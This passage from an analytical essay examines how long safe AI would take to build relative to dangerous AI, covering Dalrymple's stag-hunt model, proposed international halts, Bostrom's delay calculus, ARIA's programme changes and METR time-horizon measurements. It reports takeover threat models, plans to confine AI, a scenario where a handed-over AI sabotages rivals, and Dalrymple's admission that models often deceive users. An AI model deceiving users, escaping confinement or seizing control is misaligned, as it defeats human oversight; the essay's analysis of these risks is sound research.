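- A player who loses to a well-behaved mainstream AI keeps 10% of its value. A player who loses to a safe design keeps at least 99% of the winner's share, because Dalrymple expected a safe project to share its benefits widely.

The safe design is worth α, a fraction of what mainstream AI would be worth if nothing went wrong. For T years its owners earn only a fraction α₀ of the mainstream income, and after that they earn all of it. Money that arrives later counts for less, so

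α = α₀(1 − γ^T) + γ^T.

The discount factor γ is 1/1.0533, which Dalrymple took from the US federal funds rate, then 5.33%. In his optimistic case, the safe route takes ten years and earns 16.9% of mainstream income during that time. At this discount rate, the first ten years account for about 40% of AI's total present value and later years for the other 60%. So α is roughly 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or 0.66. The payoffs to a player are as follows.

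| | Rival builds safely | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds safely | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player races | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The player does best by doing what the rival does, whether that is building safely or racing. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to give up the hunt. It has two stable outcomes, or *Nash equilibria*, in which neither player gains by changing course alone.

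With a lower α, the game becomes a *prisoner's dilemma* or a *deadlock*. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players would prefer mutual safety to mutual racing, but each gains by racing whatever the other does. In a deadlock, the players do not prefer mutual safety to mutual racing.

### Where the fifteen years come from

Dalrymple does not derive the fifteen-year limit step by step, but his parameters are enough to reconstruct it. Two players who both build safely each expect about 0.989α, after small deductions for accidents and for coming second. Someone who races against a safe builder wins 95% of the time and then has a 50% chance of avoiding an accident, which gives 0.475. The other 5% of cases add about 0.049α. Cooperation can therefore last if

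0.989α ≥ 0.475 + 0.049α,

which means that α must be at least 0.505. The same method shows that the game is a deadlock when α is below about 0.28. The calculation also reproduces all four payoffs in the table above.

The thesis charts three cases, one showing how people saw the safe route at the time and two showing the position after a successful programme.

| Case | Years needed | Income on the way | α | Game |
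|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 0.23 | Deadlock |
| Perception after success | 13 | 6% | 0.54 | Stag hunt |
| Reality after success | 10 | 16.9% | 0.66 | Stag hunt |

Solving for T with α = 0.505 and α₀ = 5% gives a limit of 14.2 years, which was presumably rounded to get "under fifteen years". At exactly fifteen years, the safe route would have to earn nearly 9% of mainstream income.

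The 5% income has little effect on the limit, because most of the value of the safe design comes from the years after the danger is over. With no income along the way, the limit would still be about thirteen years, only one year less. Higher income makes a bigger difference: at 20% the limit is more than eighteen years, and above about 50% the players can wait forever.

A commenter on Ammann's post asked what fraction of economically valuable work would be suitable for the safe route. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple estimated that 5 to 12% of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify so tightly that only one answer is right, which leaves an AI no room to hide anything in its answer. A share of GDP is not quite a share of AI profits, but if the figures carry over, the limit is between fourteen and sixteen years.

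The estimates of T are much less well supported. Dalrymple recalled in the interview that when he proposed the architecture in 2022, he had expected the work to take five to ten years, and that Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, had said thirty to sixty. The thesis charts a disagreement of about this size without settling it. Ammann conceded that guaranteed-safe AI could be ready in time only if people could produce formal models and specifications much faster than in the past, which she expected AI to make possible. Another commenter on her post, who had been at the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* took shape, called the agenda "vaporware" and wanted to see a demonstration project. A defender replied that the paper was less than a year old and that the projects ARIA was funding would serve as tests.

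### How much the rivals would have to trust each other

A successful programme would make cooperation possible in this game but not certain, because racing would also remain stable. Dalrymple does not calculate how confident one player must be that the other will build safely, but it follows from the payoffs. In the ten-year case, building safely is the better bet only if the player puts the chance of cooperation above 57%. In the thirteen-year case, which is how he hoped people would see things after a successful programme, the chance must be above 87%.

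The required trust depends partly on how bad it is to lose. If the loser of a mainstream race kept half the value instead of a tenth, the trust required in the ten-year case would fall to 41%. An agreement to share the gains from AI might therefore help even before anyone agreed to slow down.

Ammann argues that proofs can provide some of the trust needed. A developer could prove that a system meets an agreed rule, such as a limit on the computation used in a training run, and others could check the proof without trusting the developer. With suitable cryptography, they could do this without seeing commercial secrets. Red-team tests are harder to share this way, because outsiders need a lot of sensitive information to judge them.

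This would be a real advantage, but certificates cover only the systems that somebody submits, so a rival could submit one project and keep another secret. Dalrymple himself said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that data centres "can be hidden under a mountain" and are not as easily detected as nuclear tests. Players also need the certificates when they sign the agreement, but the agreement is supposed to give them time to build, among other things, the tools for producing those certificates.

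### What they would have to believe about the danger

The 50% accident risk affects the result more than anything the programme could demonstrate. Dalrymple chose it as the least confident value, halfway between certainty that mainstream AI will cause an accident and certainty that it will not, and did not offer it as a forecast. But the players act on their own beliefs, and a player who thinks racing is fairly safe has less reason to wait. Keeping his other parameters and an income of 5% gives these limits.

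| Believed chance of an accident with mainstream AI | Lowest α for cooperation | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 1.9 years |
| 20% | 0.81 | 4.3 years |
| 30% | 0.71 | 7.1 years |
| 50% | 0.51 | 14.2 years |
| 70% | 0.30 | 25.5 years |

In the ten-year case, cooperation fails if the players estimate the risk at below about 34%. The programme could have met every technical goal without changing anyone's mind about racing, because a better controller for the electricity grid is not evidence that mainstream AI is dangerous.

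Dalrymple came to a similar view. He told the Cognitive Revolution that coordination would be very easy if everyone believed the risk of catastrophe was at least 50%, but they don't. Perceived risk, he said, has been falling since about 2024. His own estimate of the chance of doom is now below 5%. If that were the accident risk in his game, the players would wait less than a year.

The discount rate matters nearly as much. The federal funds rate, which American banks charge each other for overnight loans, is an odd basis for a decision about humanity's survival. It had fallen to 3.88% by late October 2026, according to Finder's *Federal Funds Rate History* (2026), and at that rate the fourteen-year limit becomes nineteen. A company that wanted a 10% annual return would wait less than eight years. Dalrymple also tried a rate of 1%, which economists sometimes use for the distant future. By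 the same reconstruction, an accident risk of only about 9% would then be enough for cooperation to hold in his ten-year case. At a risk of around 90%, each player would build safely whatever the other did.

A patient government and an impatient company could therefore accept the same facts but disagree about whether to wait. The game has only one kind of player, with a single discount rate, so it cannot represent this disagreement.

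Some of the game's simplifications make the limit too short. For example, it holds the yearly value of AI constant. If that value grew by 2% a year, the later years would count for more, and the limit would be about 23 years. It also assumes that the racing player gets the full value of mainstream AI from the first day. If powerful AI were still five years off when the agreement began, players would lose very little by waiting through those years.

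### A third developer

In the game, nobody else builds anything while the two players wait, so a ten-year wait differs from a five-year one only in how much income they lose. This leaves out the main reason for asking whether a safe system can be ready in time, which is that developers who started far behind could catch up during the wait.

A small extension, which is not in the thesis, shows how much this matters. Let h be the yearly chance that a third party builds a dangerous AI while the two players are still waiting, and suppose that both then lose everything. The value of mutual safety falls to

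0.989α(1 − h)^T.

In the ten-year case, a risk of 3% a year is enough to break cooperation. Mutual safety is then worth about 0.66 × 0.97¹⁰, or 0.49, while racing is still worth about 0.50. The threshold is 2.7% a year, or a 24% chance over the decade. In the thirteen-year case, there is so little margin that half a percent a year is enough.

Treating a third party's success as a total loss is close to Dalrymple's own valuation. In his game, a player who loses to mainstream AI has a 50% chance of surviving with a tenth of the value, for an expected payoff of 0.05. Using 0.05 instead of zero moves the tipping point in the ten-year case from 2.7% to 2.9%. The calculation favours the racer more by assuming that it finishes before any third party can. If a racer also needed several years, it would face some of the same risk, and the players could tolerate a higher h.

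The risk is also unlikely to be constant. If no third party could build a dangerous system in the first five years, and the chance of one doing so were 6% a year for the next five, the total risk would be 27%, again too high for the ten-year case. Because the price of a given capability falls over time, most of the danger comes late in the wait, when the players have already given up years of income and have the most to lose by carrying on.

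The two players could reduce h by policing everyone else, for example by controlling the supply of advanced chips. Dalrymple's thesis includes plans for international workshops, joint funding and shared information, but the game has no term for enforcement. On the thesis's schedule, the evidence meant to bring the rivals together would arrive in about 2028. The remaining work would take another ten to thirteen years, until sometime between 2038 and 2041, and somebody would have to keep every other developer from building a dangerous system throughout. The argument also provides no delay before 2028, while the rivals would still have no reason to stop racing.

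## 2024 to 2025: plans that secure a delay first and build afterwards

Dalrymple hoped that a working demonstration would persuade rival developers to wait. Other groups writing at about the same time thought a demonstration would come too late. They wanted governments to stop or slow frontier AI first, so that people could then work on safe AI under less pressure.

This changes the deadline. In the earlier plans, a protective AI ends the acute risk period. In most of these, an enforced agreement keeps the danger away for as long as it holds, so a safe system is in time if people can build and deploy it before the agreement breaks down. If a halt begins before any dangerous system exists and lasts T years, the condition is roughly

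B + D ≤ T,

where the build time B now depends heavily on what help the halt leaves to the builders.

### MIRI's change of strategy

In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI judged it very unlikely that alignment research would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Most of its researchers had been polled the previous autumn, and their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years. Until recently MIRI had put much more hope in a technical answer to the spread of AGI than in a treaty, but it now asked the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

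The halt would last until humanity understood the relevant phenomena drastically better and could keep such systems away from malicious or careless actors. If governments would not impose it, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a project or the whole field later. By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier research.

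MIRI thought that policy efforts were very unlikely to save anyone, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. One reader of the update thought MIRI was giving up on research too early. By this reader's count, only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and fields that look stuck can advance suddenly, as physics did in 1905. The reader could imagine a solution within ten years, perhaps much sooner. If progress is this sudden, nobody can predict how long a halt needs to last, which is a reason to tie its end to results instead of a date.

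### Twenty years, or potentially decades

*A Narrow Path* (2024) begins with Phase 0, in which countries immediately pass laws and set up institutions that should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. In the next phase, international institutions keep those measures from collapsing under rivalry between states or secret development. People turn to the science of measuring intelligence and to AI engineered to be safe by design only after these two phases.

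The plan's published summary does not explain why the first phase should last twenty years. The order of the phases suggests that the time is mainly for diplomacy, since national measures have to hold until an international system, meant to stay stable indefinitely, can take over. If so, the twenty years are not an estimate of how long it would take to build safe AI.

MIRI's governance researchers turned the call for a halt into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last decades, led by the United States and China and enforced worldwide. The researchers presented it at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring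 for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit for the ban is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations. People could still use existing models and build narrow ones, such as those for self-driving cars. The agreement depends on verification, because neither government would trust the other to stop.

Scher and colleagues argue for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it might be too short. They would prefer an agreement that could last decades but that leaders could end early. Even if alignment turned out to be easy, they expect governments to need years to deal with problems such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power. Possible conditions for lifting the halt include a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that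 its methods work, and a single AI project under global monitoring.

These plans would start the delay early, before AI systems can automate AI research, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which is far more intrusive. If the delay starts later, chips will also have spread further, and states may have built secret facilities.

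The draft treaty also rejects relying on protective technology. According to the draft, even if AI could eventually secure every important computer network, there would be a period when it could already attack the networks but had not yet secured them. Against some weapons, perhaps biological ones, there may be no affordable defence.

Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human (2025) aims instead to keep AGI and superintelligence off limits and rely on "Tool AI", systems that people can control because they lack some combination of generality, autonomy and high capability. As an example, Aguirre would limit training to 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and cap how fast anyone may run an AI. The US government would ask companies to stop larger runs and tell other countries that those runs might resume if they did not stop theirs too. Because Aguirre's goal is Tool AI, the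 halt does not have to last until somebody finishes a safe superintelligence.

### Delays that depend on who will pay for them

Greenblatt's Plans A to D, from 2025, assume less and less political will. As it falls, the delay shrinks from ten years to the few months of a leading company's head start, and the risk of an AI takeover rises. In Plan D, the company's leaders will not use even that head start to slow down, so the safety team has to do what it can while models keep getting more capable.

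In Plan C, a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead, and a delay that short allows little. Greenblatt and his colleague Thomas Larsen later wrote a roadmap for this plan, which *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap* (2026) summarises. Under the roadmap, the company should continue until its AI could take over both AI research and safety work, then pause, because a month of safety work achieves more with better AI helping. During the pause, people try to make these systems trustworthy. They then hand nearly all decisions to the AI while some of the lead remains, because the AI will need time as well.

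Greenblatt and Larsen call a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" of this plan. Even if the handover goes well, rivals will still be catching up, and the AI in charge will have to give them an alignment method that takes few extra resources, stay ahead of them, persuade governments to restrain them, or sabotage them. So even after a few months of delay, the project still needs something like Yudkowsky's pivotal act.

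*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025, includes a similar delay. In one ending, the United States and China keep racing and humanity dies. In the other, a committee of company leaders and officials slows the leading American project, which returns to AI that people can supervise and rebuilds from there. The slowdown is short because a Chinese rival is close behind. It allows enough time to bring the AI under control, but not enough for governments to prepare. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, this scenario still ends with power irreversibly concentrated in a few hands.

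In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, answered its own scenario with *AI 2040*, a much fuller version of Plan A. In this plan, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The United States and China put nearly all advanced chips under joint inspection and raise a shared limit on AI capabilities step by step. In the mid-2030s they pause once AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these systems in sealed data centres and use them for alignment research until about 2040. Larsen told Axios that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

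Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the delay should last only a decade or two. Arms treaties tend to collapse. The American and Russian START agreements lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. A secret project with a small share of the world's chips might gain a decisive lead in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let small laboratories train dangerous AI. Meanwhile, the world remains exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might help prevent. These reasons do not show that anyone can finish alignment research in that time. Once people had safely handed over control of the most dangerous weapons, Alexander would give the AI systems until 2100 to prepare for superintelligence.

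The table compares the plans.

| Plan | Delay | Who enforces it | What comes at the end | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2024 | No fixed length | Major governments | Perhaps enhanced humans, who then work on alignment | Extinction extremely likely without a halt |
| *A Narrow Path* | 20 years, then a lasting system | National, then international bodies | AI that is safe by design | Extinction, without a figure |
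| Scher and colleagues | Potentially decades | Coalition led by the US and China | Aligned superintelligence from a monitored project | Even 10% is unacceptable |
| Keep the Future Human | No fixed length | US first, then others | Controllable tools | Not comparable |
| Greenblatt's Plan B | 1 to 3 years | US government | AI trustworthy enough to take over | Between Plans A and C |
| Plan C | 1 to 12 months | Leading company | The same | Takeover arguably the most likely outcome |
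| AI Futures Project, 2026 | 10 years | US and China | Aligned AI, if possible with proofs | Loss of control probably avoided |

The risks in the last column are hard to compare, because MIRI describes what happens if nobody acts, while Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project assume that people carry out their plan. They also disagree about how hard alignment is, so a year that Greenblatt considers valuable might make almost no difference if MIRI is right.

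### Chips and algorithms that pile up

Chips and algorithms can keep improving while training is halted, and whoever resumes training can use those improvements. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability level has been falling by a factor of three each year.

Their agreement would let people keep up to sixteen top-end chips outside monitored facilities. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 100,000 such chips today (an invented figure). At the threefold rate, sixteen would be enough after about eight years, so a twenty-year halt that covered only hardware would fail before it was half over.

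For this reason the agreement also restricts research on AI algorithms. If the restrictions cut the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to 1.3, the same point would come after about thirty-three years. But progress is uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, nearly two years of ordinary progress in one step. An approach that needed few chips would undermine the agreement altogether. Scher and colleagues hope that enforcement is feasible, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research.

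*AI 2040* tries to slow progress in algorithms too, but it lets the two governments build many more data centres so that AI can do more safety research. This makes a breakdown of the deal more dangerous, because both sides would restart the race with far more computing power. *AI 2040* suggests putting China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips before its rival could seize them. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* reports that Larsen accepts that the expansion makes sense only if fast scaling brings large benefits and both the monitoring and the destruction are reliable. The destruction is the weakest part of this arrangement, because it has to work when the two governments trust each other least.

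One commenter on the announcement preferred to restrict the supply of computing power severely while letting algorithms improve, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another wanted to ban researchers from sharing their discoveries. Kokotajlo was open to this if the political will existed, but he worried that secrecy would prevent the public from judging the risks. Outsiders also could not check a safety argument for the safe system if its algorithms were secret.

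### Those who defy the halt

If only careful developers stop, the others catch up and gain the most. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years. Both estimates are for reaching today's frontier, and superintelligence might take longer.

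Scher and colleagues propose bringing in almost every country by offering access to AI infrastructure and security guarantees, and putting pressure on the rest. The pressure would start with export controls and sanctions and could go as far as actively disrupting a project. But the agreement leaves existing chips in place, and a country that withdrew might need little time to use them. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding could take a decade or more, which would give others far more time to intervene. Scher and colleagues decided against that because people would lose the use of today's AI.

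*AI 2040* estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a government secretly using the remaining 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. This estimate depends on algorithmic progress slowing down. At the historical rate, less than four years of progress would make up for having only 1.5% of the chips, and the plan requires companies to publish their algorithms, which secret projects could then use. The plan advises companies not to publish the parameters of their best models. In its default forecast, however, AI that surpasses the top human experts is only two months from superintelligence, so a secret project that stole such a model would have little work left to reach it.

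Supporters reply that even without an agreement, several AI projects already work in secret. That is true, but a halt may change which of them lead. As Bostrom points out, development could continue in the least cooperative states, or move into military programmes if the halt exempts national security.

The agreement also has to survive ordinary politics. An agreement with a constant 3.4% chance of collapsing each year has about even odds of lasting twenty years, and one with a 6.7% chance has about even odds of lasting ten. The AI Futures Project treats a full stop, which it calls Plan S, as a serious alternative. But it thinks that even a well-run version would plausibly collapse within about a decade, and that the race would then restart with little safety work done. The case for Plan S is strongest if the deal is stable and more capable AI would add danger without helping much.

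### The cost of waiting in lives

About 170,000 people die every day, and a well-behaved superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. Considering only people alive today, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal illness.

His simplest case is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence reduced everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching increases life expectancy if

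(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any risk below 97%.

Few supporters of a halt want it to last forever, however. MIRI itself wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. So Bostrom also works out how long it is worth waiting while safety work reduces the risk. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe today and r the rate at which it falls. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, which he sets at 1/40, and m₁ the rate after it, 1/1,400. The best time to launch is

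t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if this is not positive. The formula gives these waits.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 26 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.7 years |

In this model, decades of delay make sense only if the danger is very great and safety work is slow, but not so slow that waiting achieves too little. If the work is fast, people soon have what they need. MIRI's view of the danger is close to the right-hand column, so part of its dispute with Bostrom is about facts rather than values.

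The values do matter, though. Rearranging the formula shows that, in the model, launch happens once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). When safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, that threshold is a 19% chance of killing everyone. Scher and colleagues consider 10% unacceptable. Anyone who cares about people not yet born would insist on a much lower figure, since extinction would prevent all of them from living and a delay would not.

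The death rate in the model is also too high for the first years of a wait. About 170,000 people die each day, which is a little under 0.8% of the world's population per year, while the model assumes a constant rate of 1/40, or 2.5%. With the lower rate, the nine-year wait in the middle of the table becomes about twenty years. Twenty is somewhat too long, because today's population would die faster as it aged, but it shows that Bostrom's short waits depend partly on a convenient assumption about the death rate. In other versions he tries, discounting the future tends to lengthen the wait, and counting life after superintelligence as better than life now shortens it.

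Delay does even less harm if people can have better medicine without superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that if we were confident age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years for superintelligence. *AI 2040* similarly relies on AI at the level of top experts to cure diseases during the 2030s. People would give up more of these benefits under MIRI's treaty, though it allows narrow medical AI.

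Bostrom worries mainly that an international ban might never end. Whenever the launch date came, the people in charge could decide to wait a little longer, and no other country would be continuing development. He is more comfortable with a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when rivals catch up. But with that kind of pause, Greenblatt and Larsen expect a takeover.

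### Who would do the building

If the builders of a safe system need AI to help them, a halt that begins before that AI exists delays the safe system too. *AI 2040* avoids this by letting AI improve under inspection until it can do most of the research. The plan's safety depends on keeping the AI systems confined, and Alexander accepts that the same methods would not confine a superintelligence.

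Scher and colleagues would not take that chance, because early AGI may be unable to solve alignment quickly. A more capable version would be more likely to succeed but also more dangerous. People would also have to get honest work out of systems they cannot yet trust. The treaty lets people keep using existing models, so starting it later would give the builders more capable models to work with, but would also leave everyone else with more dangerous ones.

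Yudkowsky and Soares would leave alignment to enhanced humans or to brain emulations, which are copies of human brains running on computers. Soares argues in MIRI's 2024 update that regulators may struggle to tell when AI has become safe enough for development to resume, while it is much clearer whether a brain emulation works.

Brain emulation is the fastest way to do without AI researchers, but developing it may require them. Greenblatt and Larsen guess, with very low confidence, that it could arrive three to five years after fairly powerful AI, given an enormous amount of AI labour and perhaps trillions of dollars. They think there is almost no hope of achieving it within Plan C's lead.

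Biological enhancement could begin without powerful AI but would take longer. Kokotajlo thinks it is almost impossible to greatly raise the whole population's intelligence within thirty years, but that a small group of exceptional children is more plausible. He also worries that some enhanced people would use their abilities to build superintelligence faster, though the commenter who raised the idea expected the majority to want to stop them. Children born at the start of a twenty-year halt would barely be adults when it ended, so a plan that relies on them needs a halt of perhaps thirty or forty years, longer than the START treaties lasted.

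## 2025 to mid-2026: frontier AI overtakes the schedule

The plans for a halt were still proposals, but ARIA was already funding Dalrymple's approach when it found that frontier AI had overtaken that work. In November 2025, about a year and a half into the Safeguarded AI programme, the agency cancelled an £18 million award shortly before applications were due to close. The award would have funded a team to train AI systems to work with the programme's gatekeeper. Dalrymple had come to expect that the leading AI companies would soon produce many of the same abilities without ARIA's help.

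He explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had also exceeded his expectations. He told colleagues that he would probably reject every team. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

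The decision makes sense. If a specialist team needs two years to train a model that writes good proofs, and general models will be able to write them within one, the team's work will be obsolete before it is finished. But ARIA also gave up the secrecy that Dalrymple had wanted for this work, since the abilities would now come from companies that had never agreed to his precautions.

ARIA moved the money into its open-source toolkit for formal models and proofs. Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would train new models on the toolkit, since a proof checker is harder to cheat than ordinary software tests. He also hoped that the improved models would then use the toolkit more effectively.

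ARIA then cancelled the second round of funding for demonstrations in fields such as electricity grids, but let the existing projects finish. According to ARIA's programme page, the demonstrations were meant to show a much safer way of offering AI to customers than a general chat service. This assumed that high-risk AI might not be openly available, and ARIA now considered that assumption false. A safe service does little to stop an attacker who can download a dangerous model elsewhere.

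### What ARIA conceded

Nora Ammann took over the programme in spring 2026 and rewrote its thesis that May. Thesis v2 gives a second reason for the change of course: a timely international consensus on using a gatekeeper had become less likely. This matters more for the timing condition than the cancelled award does, because the consensus was supposed to delay dangerous AI and the new thesis has no other way to do so. Faster progress does not necessarily make the safe system later relative to dangerous AI, since it brings helper AI forward too.

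ARIA conceded much less about the method. In November 2025 it said its conviction in the vision was unchanged, and it cancelled the larger demonstrations before anyone could find out whether they would work. Nobody has shown that a proof-checked controller cannot run a grid. Dalrymple expected frontier companies to supply many of the abilities needed to use the tools, which leaves open who would build the world model and agree on the specification.

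Still, "the vision" has narrowed. ARIA made that statement six months before Ammann's thesis dropped the consensus as a goal. When ARIA announced her appointment, it described the unchanged core mission as building a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI. In 2024, the toolkit was a means of persuading rivals to stop racing. Ammann expects other people to build the most important applications after the programme ends in late 2027.

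### Resilience instead of a single system

In place of the consensus, Ammann wants to speed up improvements in *societal resilience*, a society's ability to withstand attacks and failures. She begins with cybersecurity, where AI is making attackers more capable. An earlier American military research programme set a precedent for defence when its formally verified software held up under sustained attack by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. The work needed for verification grew too fast as systems got larger, but Ammann hopes that AI can do most of it.

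Dalrymple's leading idea for a first product was a formally verified firewall, partly because many power grids, water systems and air traffic control systems now send their signals over the internet instead of dedicated wires. He also preferred information technology because people can quickly find out whether something works, and he thought shorter timelines meant the work had to have an effect sooner. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects. Some aim to contain AI agents, and others aim to protect code that runs on millions of Android devices.

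This changes the form of the timing condition. A single stabilizing system is either ready before dangerous AI spreads or it is not, while resilience comes in pieces with separate deadlines. For each piece *i*, such as a water company's firewall, the condition is

H_i + B_i + D_i ≤ F_i + L_i + Δ_i.

If the firewall is two years late, the water company is exposed for that time, but anyone who has already installed a similar one is protected. Useful work can also begin with AI helpers much weaker than a system that could model the world, and no rival has to agree.

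The weakness of resilience is that attackers will look for whatever is still unprotected. A verified firewall does not stop an employee from giving away a password, or protect anyone from an engineered disease. An AI trying to take control would need only one open route. Resilience is therefore a reasonable answer to misuse, where partial protection helps, but a much weaker answer to takeover. It stabilizes the world only once the protection is nearly complete, and Ammann sets no date for that.

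She also needs the frontier models to remain usable. Nobody has to trust an AI's proofs blindly, but how much work people get out of these models depends on how aligned and reliable the models are. One of her open questions is whether to assume the models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

### Dalrymple changes his mind about alignment

ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as routine, since programme directors usually serve three years and Dalrymple had served almost three. He became a technical adviser. In April 2026 he started his own alignment initiative, according to the notes for Harris, Raskin and Dalrymple's podcast episode *Have We Trained AI to Lie to Itself* (2026). The notes give no reason, but he had described a large change in his views in two dialogues published that January.

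Davidad had designed the Open Agency Architecture as a stopgap because he expected AI with trustworthy values to come too late. By January 2026 he thought such AI was on its way. In *Dialogue*, he argued that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading models had grasped what it means to be good instead of mirroring human values. He said this made alignment "much much easier" than he had thought.

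In the second dialogue, Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, davidad said that ordinary AI development, including AI that improves itself, would probably lead to systems that could end the acute risk period in a broadly acceptable way. He still put the risk at 5 to 8%, which he considered unacceptable, but he now opposed a pause. He said that a pause would have been better in 2023, when he spoke in favour of international governance at the Bletchley summit, but that by 2026 openly available methods were close to producing dangerous capabilities and defenders needed aligned superintelligence as soon as possible, for example to rewrite all critical software with proofs.

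If he is right, the safe system is more or less what frontier companies are already building. The extra build time B is then short, and a general pause would delay the safe system as well as dangerous AI. His list of useful work included ARIA's toolkit, but most of the list was work on the models themselves, such as writing better principles for training them and finding better ways to see what happens inside them. The new initiative presumably takes up the work on models.

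Dalrymple gave thin evidence for a conclusion with such consequences. He said that his confidence had returned over the previous year through talking to language models about the subject, and that he would have found this very suspicious in 2024. Gabriel Alfour, who argued against him in the first dialogue, said that the models regularly lied to him and that people who talk to them a lot adapt to them without noticing. Dalrymple agreed that models often try to deceive their users, and that they do not reliably act on the idea of goodness he thinks they have learned. Vals asked whether such impressions should outweigh the case for a pause, which would lower the risk under a much wider range of assumptions. They ran out of time before Dalrymple could answer.

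### Measuring how fast AI is improving

Dalrymple and Ammann both cited METR's *time horizons*. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group has skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful ones take. An AI then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

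p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p(t) is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and β measures how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the task and not how long the AI works, which is usually several times less. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

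Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year. Forecasters had recently expected slower growth. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. A 5.5-month doubling time implies growth of only about four and a half times a year.

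The level of the horizon is much less certain than its growth. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but models soon caught up with these too. Understanding AI pointed out that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR later warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used much longer tasks to extend the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

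*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. This error is small for a schedule measured in years, because at the current rate time horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months.

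The meaning of a given horizon is less clear. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) add that nobody knows what horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

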